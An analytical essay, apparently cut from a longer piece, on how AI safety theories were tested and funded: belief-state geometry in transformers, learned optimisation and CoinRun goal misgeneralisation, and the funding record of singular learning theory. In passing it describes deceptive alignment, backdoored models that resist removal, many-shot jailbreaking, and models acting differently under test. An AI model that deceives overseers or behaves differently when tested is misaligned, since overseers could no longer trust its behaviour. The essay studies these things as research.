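| B, A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |

An observer of Mess3 never becomes certain of its hidden state. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next token does the same to the copies. The resulting points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Once the researchers choose the generator, Bayes' rule fixes the position of every point.

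Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 from up to ten earlier ones. It never saw the hidden states. They then recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input and fitted a linear probe, which is an ordinary linear regression from activations to belief states:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of activations and b is the calculated belief state. The regression fits the 195 numbers in W and c, but the theory assigns a position to each of the 88,572 different sequences of one to ten tokens.

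The probe recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, a typical error of about two percentage points in each probability. It did about as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so regression alone can't produce the pattern. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

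A post from April 2024 with the same title, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, presents this as a specific prediction made in advance. The shape was specific, since nobody could have adjusted it afterwards to fit the network. The theory was less specific about where and how to look for it. It implies that a very good predictor must keep the relevant information somewhere, but not that the final layer holds it or that a linear probe can read it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves a similar task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The experiment supports the auxiliary assumption that trained networks do represent them linearly.

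### Beliefs or next-token predictions

The fractal has an obvious rival explanation. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is

0.114 + 0.659 × (probability of state A)

and the same holds for B and C. A plot of the correct next-token predictions is therefore the same fractal at about two-thirds of the size. A network that stored only these predictions, which training directly rewards, would pass the same linear probe. It would still be a mild surprise to find them in this form, because a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of probabilities. But the picture that made the result famous does little to show that networks track hidden states.

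A second generator, RRXOR, gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of these states with the distances that each account implies. Belief states explained 95% of the variation, and next-token predictions explained only 31%.

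The researchers found this pattern only when they combined activations from all the layers. They explain that the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers who don't find the pattern in one layer can still look for it in others.

Suppose a funder is 20% confident that transformers track belief states and not just next-token predictions. The Mess3 result might have been 90% likely if they do and 70% likely if they don't, in which case it would raise the funder's confidence only to 24%. If the RRXOR result was 80% likely if they do and 10% likely if they don't, it would then raise the funder's confidence to 72%.

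### What a probe can show

A probe can also find information that a network never learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on generators with four hidden states. Linear probes explained 78% to 93% of the variation in the belief states on average, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the hidden state. But probes of untrained transformers did about as well, and a probe given only the last four tokens did at least as well as either. Even with random weights, a transformer passes a mixture of recent tokens to its later layers, and a regression can estimate the belief state fairly well from that mixture.

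By contrast, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that randomly initialised networks fitted much worse than trained ones, on Mess3 and on two more exotic processes. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate those two, but the theory still gives each a compact pattern, and both transformers and an older type of network learned it. The two studies' results probably differ partly because their generators do. In X's study, a few recent tokens were nearly enough to determine the belief state, whereas the fine detail of a fractal depends on a longer history. Researchers therefore need to test an untrained network each time rather than rely on a high score alone.

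A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on sequences from two generators that respond to each other, located the activations that represented beliefs about one generator, and replaced them with the beliefs that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new beliefs implied, and partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried, but where it did, the network was using the information the probe had found.

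The results now extend beyond toy networks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 generators to six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The models had not been trained on this data and had to work out each generator from the prompt. Probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99.

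Balcells and colleagues also tested the rival explanation, that the network stores only its next-token predictions. For each generator, they calculated how much information a belief state contains beyond the next-token prediction, which is none for Mess3 and a good deal for others. In most comparisons, the extra information they found in the activations closely followed the calculated amount, with correlations of 0.85 or more. A network that stored only its next predictions would not produce this relationship. However, the researchers selected generators that the models could predict well, and they have not settled whether the extra information affects predictions further ahead.

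### Amendments and sharper predictions

The theory did not predict the activations found partway through a one-layer transformer. After attention but before the final step of processing, they form a different fractal from the calculated one. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, attribute this to a limit of the architecture. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. When they rewrote the update equation with this restriction, it gave the observed fractal.

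This is accommodation, since they knew the shape before they amended the theory. But the new equation also implies that, in Mess3, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step into the past, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With x = 0.15, each token should receive 55% as much attention as the one after it. The trained network's attention followed this curve closely, so the amendment explained more than the observation that prompted it.

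The group's sharpest numerical test came a year later, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five independent generators in parallel and merged their outputs into 432 distinct tokens, so nothing in the data revealed the five parts. A network could track all combinations of hidden states jointly, using 242 dimensions, or track each generator separately, using ten. Since measured activations always contain some noise, the researchers counted how many dimensions covered 95% of the variation. They found 11, compared with the 135 implied by joint tracking and the ten implied by separate tracking.

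Few of the predictions in the other cases included both a number and the number expected under a rival account. But a third account also implies a small number of dimensions. The probability of a merged token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm, which the output layer must produce, is a sum of five terms. A network that stored only the information needed for those sums would use at most 12 dimensions. The result therefore rules out the joint account but doesn't show that the network tracks hidden states. The researchers note that in these generators each belief state corresponds to exactly one next-token prediction.

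They also replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the generators separately lost information that would have improved predictions. More surprisingly, the networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, and with enough noise they later expanded to recover that information.

### Goals that training did not specify

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out learned-optimisation theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), with hardly any reference to experiments. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters, and it might produce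 a network that is also an optimiser. That network would have its own objective, called a mesa-objective, which the developers would not have chosen. Training would favour any mesa-objective that led to good scores on the training tasks, even if it led to bad behaviour elsewhere.

The paper uses a simple model to argue that varied tasks encourage this. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. It can build a network that does an amount of searching x for itself, at a cost of f(x), and spend the rest on tuning the network for each situation. The total effort that benefits any one situation is

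(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) = x², for example, this is greatest when x = N/2. A network that faces 100 kinds of situation should then do ten times as much searching of its own as one that faces ten, provided P is large enough. Nobody can measure P or f for a real network, so the model can predict only that a network facing more kinds of situation will do more searching of its own, not how much more.

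Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong goal learns to behave as if it had the right one.

They deliberately gave no examples of trained networks with mesa-objectives. They expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems, and thought it would be hard to recognise because nobody had a precise, general definition of an optimiser. They did imagine an agent that earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for a door or for something red. The theory allowed either outcome, so neither could have refuted it.

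### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such situations in video games, including CoinRun and the cheese maze that Turner's team later studied. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels.

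The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) also measured a small surplus, of 3.63%, and suggests it might only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

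An agent that runs to the end might have the goal of reaching the wall there or of moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall. In 950 test images, its estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. One part of the agent therefore seemed to be directed at moving right and another at reaching the wall, which fits poorly with the idea that a trained network has a single mesa-objective.

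Randomly placing the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. But in the maze, the mouse kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. The theory had not specified how much variety in the training levels either game would need.

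A further experiment closely resembled the imagined case of the red doors. An agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

### The ordinary explanation

Machine-learning researchers already knew that networks often fail on data unlike their training data. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise an animal by its usual background. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from training which one its designers meant. Anyone familiar with such shortcuts could have predicted that it might learn the easier one.

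Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They classify goal misgeneralisation as a type of failure on unfamiliar data, and say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can learn to keep moving right without doing any search. If their result had a probability of 0.9 if trained networks tend to develop mesa-objectives, and 0.75 if they only learn useful shortcuts, it should raise a funder's confidence in mesa-objectives from 20% to 23%.

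The experiment adds something to the ordinary explanation, which predicts that an agent will do badly in unfamiliar levels but not how. The agent remained competent when it could have blundered into the first obstacle, and a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure, which compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a device following fixed responses. The test classified their example paths correctly, but they constructed those paths by hand in a small gridworld, and they expect the calculation to be impractical in complex environments.

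To test for mesa-optimisation itself, researchers could take an agent that runs right and add a new object, such as a portal on the left that leads to the right-hand end of the level. They could let the agent learn what portals do without rewarding it for using them. An agent that plans towards the right-hand end should then sometimes go left, while one that moves right out of habit should not.

A comparison like CoinRun's is much harder to run on a frontier language model. Langosco's group knew which two goals their training had confused because they had designed it that way. A language model's training could confuse many different goals, and its developers may not know which confusions matter. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. This suggests that training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the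 tasks it covers, a risk described in learned-optimisation theory. But the finding doesn't show that the model searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, so it leaves Hubinger's central claim about as uncertain as CoinRun did.

### Exactness and relevance to safety

The belief-state experiments mainly strengthen the link from measurement back to theory. Mathematicians had already proved what an optimal predictor must keep track of. The experiments support the auxiliary assumptions that trained transformers are close enough to optimal predictors for the proof to apply, and that they store belief states in a readable form.

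They give much less support to the next link, from the theory to a benefit for safety. In its progress report, Simplex (2025), the organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, calls the original result a first step towards understanding what developers are training AI systems to do. The obvious next step is to study ordinary language, but nobody can calculate the correct belief states for it. Even for a realistic board game, the belief states would need more dimensions than the network has. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) examines whether models trained on ordinary text develop similar patterns.

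The CoinRun result supports the link to safety more strongly, because the failure it demonstrates is itself a safety problem. It also led to a remedy, more varied training, though developers can apply it precisely only if they know which goals their training fails to distinguish. The result hardly strengthens the link from measurement back to Hubinger's theory.

A funder might give belief-state research a 3% chance of yielding a useful safety method if its theory is true, and learned-optimisation research a 30% chance.

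| | Confidence in the theory | Chance of a useful method |
|---|---|---|
| Belief states | 20% → 72% | 0.6% → 2.2% |
| Learned optimisation | 20% → 23% | 6% → 6.9% |

With these guesses, the exact prediction more than triples the chance of a useful method, but learned-optimisation research remains the better prospect by a factor of three. The table also undervalues CoinRun in one respect, because one clear case was enough to show a doubtful funder that a trained agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, whether or not the agent had a mesa-objective. One agent in a simple game is little evidence of how often this will happen in advanced systems.

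Researchers could try to make a single prediction both exact and relevant. One question in the April 2024 post is whether computational mechanics could help to study situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, in small networks. For example, researchers could generate sequences in which one hidden state represents a test and another represents real use, and train a small agent that gets more reward by behaving differently in each. They could calculate how confident the agent should be, after each token, that it is in a test. They could then replace that belief inside the network, as Ehrlich and colleagues did in their own network, to check whether it controls the agent's behaviour.

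## What funders paid for, why, and what followed

Funders seldom publish the odds they give a theory, but some publish their reasons for a grant. The published reasons for funding work on singular learning theory (SLT) span 2023 to 2026. In that time, the group now known as Timaeus went from a six-month trial costing about $143,000 to joining an organisation with a $160 million grant, and it repeatedly told funders that its predictions had come true.

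### A six-month trial

In mid-2023, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund to find out whether developmental interpretability was a viable approach to alignment. The approach uses SLT to study how structure forms in a network during training. The group planned to finish analysing the toy network that arranges arrows in polygons, and to do a similar analysis of the circuits in language models that continue repeated patterns. It also planned to look for phase transitions in other networks and sort the weights at each transition into "state" variables (roughly, the weights that jump) and "control" variables (roughly, the weights that drive the jump).

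The group expected to have enough evidence after six months to confirm that the approach was viable. It also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

It did say that it would look for signs that phase transitions were absent as well as present, but it set no number of transitions, or of models, below which it would conclude that the approach had failed. Some of the work was also well advanced, since the group already had preliminary results on the toy network. Timaeus later acknowledged that two of the papers in its first progress report were mostly or entirely finished before it launched in October 2023. Such papers may be good evidence for SLT, but a funder can't treat them as tests that the grant made possible.

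When the group closed the project on Manifund in 2024, it called the work "a major success" and wrote that the main predictions of SLT and developmental interpretability had been validated in several settings. It had completed both analyses it had promised by name. It had not yet sorted the weights into state and control variables, but planned to do so in the following months.

The experiments support a weaker claim. The number calculated for the toy network held only for an ideal Bayesian learner, and nobody had derived the stages of the two small transformers from SLT. The group used "validated" both for a number calculated in advance and for a looser resemblance, and a funder would have had to read the papers to tell which it meant.

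The claim also grew as other people repeated it. In 2024 Timaeus told donors that larger models do not go through the same kind of sharp transitions as small ones, and it had begun to speak of developmental stages instead. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) still thought that the existence and significance of phase transitions had been validated, though he says he was not well placed to judge the agenda's prospects.

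### Bets on people

Four Manifund regrantors paid for the trial, giving $143,200 in total according to Richardson. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, gave the most, and the others were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, which Richardson considers the ideal case for regranting because a donor can benefit from an expert's private knowledge of a researcher.

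Abramovitch, who manages a crypto trading fund, gave $10,000, enough to take the project past a $125,000 threshold. He liked having a variety of interpretability approaches, thought the researchers were good value, and wanted to bring Murfet into the field. He added that if SLT had merit, much of what is known in physics and chemistry would apply directly, but wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" whether it did.

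Kidd co-directs MATS, the mentorship programme that Hoogland had attended. He gave $20,000, about half the cost of one paper. Hoogland's research and Murfet's way of presenting his own had impressed him, and he wanted Australia to have a dedicated AI safety organisation. The group needed money within a week to hire another research assistant, and he thought the larger funders were reluctant or at least slower. Kidd had read several of the group's posts and watched several talks, and still felt he did not fully understand the research direction, but he was confident enough to give $20,000 without spending longer on it.

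This was a sensible way to make a small grant, because judging applicants a regrantor already knows costs far less than checking their mathematics. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed 200 hours to check the theory and its experiments, the check would cost $40,000, twice what Kidd gave.

The weakness is that several people's judgements may rest on the same few impressions. Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement of Hoogland, and knew Hoogland from the programme where Hubinger had mentored him. Suppose a later funder sees three endorsements, and each alone would double the odds that the research succeeds. If the endorsements are independent, they should raise the funder's confidence from 20% to 67%. If all three come from one person's impression, they should raise it only to 33%.

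The public support probably did influence later funders. Hoogland told Richardson that it gave the research credibility while the idea was still new, and that he was fairly sure it helped significantly to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Manifund (2025) also thinks Hubinger's and Kidd's public comments likely helped the group get money from that fund. The fund's 2023 grant was $455,000 by Manifund's most recent count, though Richardson rounds it to $500,000. Abramovitch, by contrast, ruled out giving more for the time being because the group now had money.

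### A request for $670,000

By about mid-2024, Timaeus had raised $800,000 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It asked for another $670,000 over eight months, three quarters of it for staff, in a second Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*.

The group first wrote that it had confirmed that phase transitions are real in simple models, had found hidden stages in larger ones, and was now confident that the approach was viable. It then argued that the local learning coefficient (LLC) was ready for practical problems in AI safety, and proposed four applications.

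- Simplicity and deception. Hubinger and others had trained a backdoor into a language model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. When they trained the model to stop, it learned a more specific backdoor instead. They suspected that SGD prefers simple changes, and Timaeus wanted to study this with the free energy formula and the LLC.
- Backdoor detection. A model with a backdoor may compute differently on inputs that look almost the same. Timaeus expected the LLC, measured separately on each kind of input, to pick up the difference.
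- Many-shot jailbreaking. A user fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving until the model joins in. Timaeus wanted to study how the model's way of computing changes over the course of such a prompt.
- A minimal understanding-based evaluation. Timaeus would combine these tools into a test that goes beyond a model's behaviour, and demonstrate it on models with deliberately engineered deception and backdoors.

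The case for funding the proposal therefore depended on a theory that fits small networks also helping with safety, which Murfet's sceptic had doubted.

Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, supported the request. He praised Timaeus for executing its plans well and quickly assembling a strong team. He also gave the group some credit for popularising the study of how networks change during training, which another organisation's interpretability team had since taken up. But he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach could work, and he asked other donors not to defer to him on it. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

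Gleave also said he wanted more evidence than usual because he had seen several elegant theories explain little about real networks. One was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by a much simpler model. In Bayesian terms, he started from a lower probability because of how similar theories had turned out. A funder who starts at 5% instead of 20% should reach only 49% after the surprising success in the earlier example, where the other funder reached 82%. Gleave added that if SLT were a dead end, he would expect Timaeus to recognise this and move on to something valuable, which is a reason to fund a good team even while doubting its theory.

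Manifund's Austin Chen approved the grant, noting that Timaeus had been one of the projects regrantors were most excited about the year before. Timaeus raised $80,680, or 12% of the amount it had requested.

### What became of the four applications

Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 with an account of each application.

| Application | What Timaeus did with it | Where the ideas went |
|---|---|---|
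| Simplicity and deception | Wrote a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* | The applied work continues in *Patterning*, which targets biases in reward models |
| Backdoor detection | Built no detector | Someone else independently completed a similar project, using a related method |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Did not do the project | Timaeus studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* |
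| Understanding-based evaluation | Worked on it but did not publish it | Some ideas went into a paper on compression, funded by UK AISI |

Hoogland says the group didn't try to complete all four because it lacked the money and because priorities change during research. The shortage matters less than one might think from the 12%. According to Timaeus (2025), the group had about $2.5 million for 2025, nearly four times what it had asked Manifund's donors for. It could probably have afforded the remaining applications if it had still thought them the best use of its time.

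The evaluation project got the most attention. Timaeus worked with UK AISI on this project, called "singular psychometrics", to test whether the LLC could be used to distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill. In early 2025, Timaeus expected to finish by the end of March. Other researchers then independently took up some of the main ideas, including item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Hoogland thought this had reduced the project's value.

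In early 2025 Timaeus also set a goal of demonstrating concrete safety improvements in current frontier models within six to twelve months. None of the four outcomes is such an improvement, although the group had other projects. It had more success with its engineering forecast. It had seen no fundamental obstacle to estimating the LLC in models with billions of parameters, and by early 2025 it had made such estimates. It had worried that large models would need a prohibitive number of samples, but a few hundred were often enough.

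How much these outcomes count against SLT's usefulness depends mainly on whether the backdoor project counts as a success for SLT. The method that worked was the Bayesian influence function, which Hoogland describes as closely related to the LLC measured on particular data. Suppose a funder in 2024 gave SLT a 10% chance of being useful for safety, and expected at least one of the four applications to work by 2026 with probability 0.5 if SLT was useful and 0.15 if it wasn't. If the backdoor detector doesn't count, because Timaeus did not build it, the funder's confidence should fall to 6%. If it does count, because its method is so closely related to the LLC, the funder's confidence should rise to 27%.

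Nobody had decided beforehand how to count such a case. Partial credit seems fairest, because the proposal was about a family of measurements and one of them worked. But statisticians used influence functions long before anyone applied SLT to neural networks, so the detector's success doesn't depend on SLT alone.

The abandoned plans are weaker evidence than a failed experiment would have been. If Timaeus had built the detector and found that it missed most backdoors, donors would have learned something about the LLC. Instead, they mainly learned what the group preferred to work on. Gleave had expected Timaeus to change course if necessary, and it did, but only from one use of SLT to another.

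### From operating expenses to $160 million

In January 2025, Timaeus received two grants totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses, both recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The public entry, Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), gives the purpose in one sentence: Timaeus seeks to use SLT to understand how training data and a model's architecture determine how it generalises, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The entry describes a hoped-for benefit and doesn't mention any successful prediction.

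Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists two 2025 grants from the same funder, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller figure probably refers to the January money.

In the same period, Timaeus reported that it had verified key predictions of SLT, but said this did not establish whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether better scientific understanding would make AI safer. This statement was more careful than the 2024 close-out, and it made the same distinction between correctness and usefulness as the sceptic had.

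In 2026, people from Timaeus and UK AISI's Alignment Team founded Resolution, at first under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it. The founders hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They described their research as a portfolio of bets, all of which could fail. Resolution's research areas include SLT, game theory, and scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise more capable AI.

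Coefficient Giving then gave slightly more than the founders' initial target. Of the $160 million, Resolution receives $108 million as a base. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs, and none of the money depends on an experiment's outcome.

Coefficient Giving's public reasons for the grant concern the team and the urgency of the work. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety and an example of betting big from the start where it has high conviction. It describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving that is scaling up rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that an organisation can do more with money today than with the same amount in two years, because hiring and planning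 take time.

It has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, $10 million for a mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Its spending on technical AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

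Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $15,000 an hour. If a grantmaker spent 200 hours checking SLT's experiments, $3 million of other grants would have to wait. But an outside expert could do the same check for $40,000, which is twice Kidd's grant and only 0.025% of Resolution's. The argument that excused a quick decision in 2023 therefore doesn't hold for a grant as large as Resolution's. Urgency isn't a reason to skip the check either, because an expert could do it while the organisation hires.

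### Why the record can't show that predictions brought in the money

The order of events gives only loose support to the idea that funders paid for confirmed predictions.

| When | Money | Main SLT results by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $143,200 from Manifund regrantors | Preliminary work on the toy network |
| Late 2023 | $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | The toy network |
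| From mid-2024 | $80,680 of the $670,000 requested on Manifund | Also the two small transformers |
| January 2025 | $1,557,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Also single attention heads, and the move from ridge regression to memorising |
| 2026 | $160 million from Coefficient Giving to Resolution | Also the gridworld and much larger language models |

Funders gave about $600,000 before Timaeus had published anything on transformers. The funding request that relied most openly on the claim of validation raised an eighth of its target. Funders gave much larger sums later, but by then the group had more staff, more papers, better tools and better-known supporters, any of which could have persuaded them.

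A successful experiment is some evidence that the theory is right, but it also shows that the researchers can design a difficult experiment, finish it and write it up. Funders who care mainly about the team would respond to such a paper even if it did not raise their confidence in the theory. To separate the two effects, we would need a group that did equally good work, reported that its prediction had failed, and then asked the same funders for money. The field is so small that few groups would fit that description.

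Grantmakers could give better evidence of what influences their funding by recording how probable they think the theory is before and after each major result. If a grantmaker's confidence in SLT had risen only from 20% to 22% while its grants grew tenfold, something other than the predictions must have caused the increase in funding.

None of the criteria that UK AISI published for its Alignment Project directly covers whether a theory's predictions have come true, so they don't settle the matter either. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, for a different reason. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for foundational, conceptual and uncorrelated work because nobody yet knows which approaches will last as AI becomes more capable.

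For a funder with that aim, a theory can be worth backing even when it is probably wrong. If ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. An applicant could therefore win such a grant with an unusual idea that has not yet produced a successful prediction.

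### Funders of shard theory and belief-state research

The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants both gave money for the maze experiments on shard theory. In 2023, Abramovitch gave $15,000 to Lisa Thiergart, a member of the maze team, and the researcher David Dalrymple for a related project to combine activation steering with brain–computer interfaces. He cited promising early results from steering, and also counted it in the project's favour that Dalrymple had proposed it before seeing the original results. Funders rarely give credit for foresight in this way.

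Prediction in the older sense played a part in this funding decision, but a limited one. Abramovitch wrote that he was betting far more on the people than on the project, and that he doubted many people were qualified to judge the project. Some months later it had not started, because it hadn't reached its minimum funding. Abramovitch said that he liked Thiergart's honesty about this and remained optimistic about her.

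In 2024 Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that recruits experienced academics from other fields into AI safety. He listed Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, which predicted a fractal inside a transformer, among the highlights of its record. He cited this work as evidence that PIBBSS is good at finding people, and did not discuss whether the prediction was risky. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that he values the programme partly for "blue sky" research that is unlikely to succeed but might be critical in the worst cases. He said he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts.

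### Counting only the hits

Manifund now presents Timaeus as its best example. Manifund treats the 2023 grants as if they had bought shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million and divides by the money raised in 2023:

(0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53

By this estimate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had spent. The result depends heavily on the 20%, which Manifund offers as a conservative guess. At 5% the return would be 13-fold, and at 50% it would be 133-fold.

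The larger problem is that the calculation counts another donor's grant as the return, whereas a startup's investors eventually share in profits that come from customers. The calculation shows that the regrantors backed a group that Coefficient Giving later wanted to back as well, but not that either of them made AI safer. And since the early public support helped the group raise more, the regrantors partly produced the return that is now used as proof of their judgement.

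A proposal in the comments on Manifund's post has the same difficulty. A reader suggested that when a large funder backs a project, it should repay the small funder who backed it first. This would encourage people to fund promising projects early instead of waiting for others, but it would also reward them for guessing what large funders like.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. The underlying idea is sound, since if one grant in a hundred does enough good to justify the cost of all hundred, the programme is worthwhile even if the other 99 fail. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) gives the example of what became MATS, which was some students' side project when it received its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019.

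But a hit can prove a programme's value only if somebody measures the good it did, and a hit that consists of later funding can easily happen by chance. Suppose a programme makes 50 grants at random, and each has a 5% chance of attracting a very large donor later. The chance that at least one does is 92%, so almost any programme of that size could have a success story like the one about Timaeus.

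Funders' reviews also tend to leave out the most informative failures. Richardson's review lists three excellent grants and three less suitable ones, and none of the six involved a theory whose predictions failed. He criticises the less suitable ones mainly for being a poor fit for regranting, for example because the organisation already had plenty of money or because a regrantor was funding his own project. One regrantor disputed his inclusion in that group, partly because the project had been public for only a couple of weeks.

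Grantees' requests also leave gaps in the public record. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023*, which covers the Long-Term Future Fund's grants since January 2022, that 52 of the fund's 327 grantees asked it not to publish a report on their grants. They may have had good reasons, such as privacy. Still, if the omitted grants did worse than the rest, the published ones would give readers too good an impression of the fund.

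### Predictions before the grant, and scores after it

Funders could remove much of this uncertainty by having applicants post a few predictions on a dated public page before the money arrives, each with a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For the backdoor project, Timaeus might have written, "Given 20 models, ten with backdoors, the LLC will pick out at least eight of the ten, with no more than two false alarms." It might also have stated whether somebody else's success with a related method would count.

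The funder would ask people with rival accounts to give probabilities for the same predictions. For SLT, those people could include Dmitry Vaintrob, who thinks the experiments don't depend on singularities, and researchers who attribute the stages to separate components, each with its own learning curve. Paying two rivals $1,000 each would have added 0.3% to the $670,000 request.

Afterwards the funder could compare them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

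score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the probability a forecaster assigned to a prediction, and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a theorist gives each of five predictions a probability of 90%, and a rival gives each 60%.

| Predictions that come true | Theorist's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.33 | 0.24 |
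| Four of five | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With three successes out of five, the theorist could truthfully tell donors that most of the predictions had come true, even though the rival had forecast the results better. With four successes, the theorist's forecasts would be better than the rival's. If both had given the same probabilities, their scores would be equal however many predictions succeeded, and the results would give the donor no reason to prefer either account. Comparing scores also discourages applicants from choosing very safe predictions, because a rival would be just as sure of them.

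Researchers would need to be free to change their plans, as Timaeus did. They could publicly withdraw a prediction at any time before seeing the result, with a sentence explaining why. A funder could hold back the last tenth of the money until the scores are published. For the 2023 trial, that would have been about $14,000. Funders would also have to keep supporting some good researchers whose predictions fail, or applicants would soon learn to avoid risky predictions.

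No one asks for anything like this in the public comments on these grants, but parts of the procedure already exist. Manifund considers its regrants better documented than those of any other AI safety grantmaker, and its regrantors often list their reservations and conflicts of interest alongside their reasons. Some applicants there write a premortem, an account of how the project is most likely to fail. Richardson found the one from SaferAI, an AI risk management research group, especially helpful in judging the grant.

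Kidd helped pay for a project to assess the impact of AI safety organisations, although he runs or advises several such organisations. He therefore asked the researcher to put the key results in a public database, where other people could spot discrepancies.

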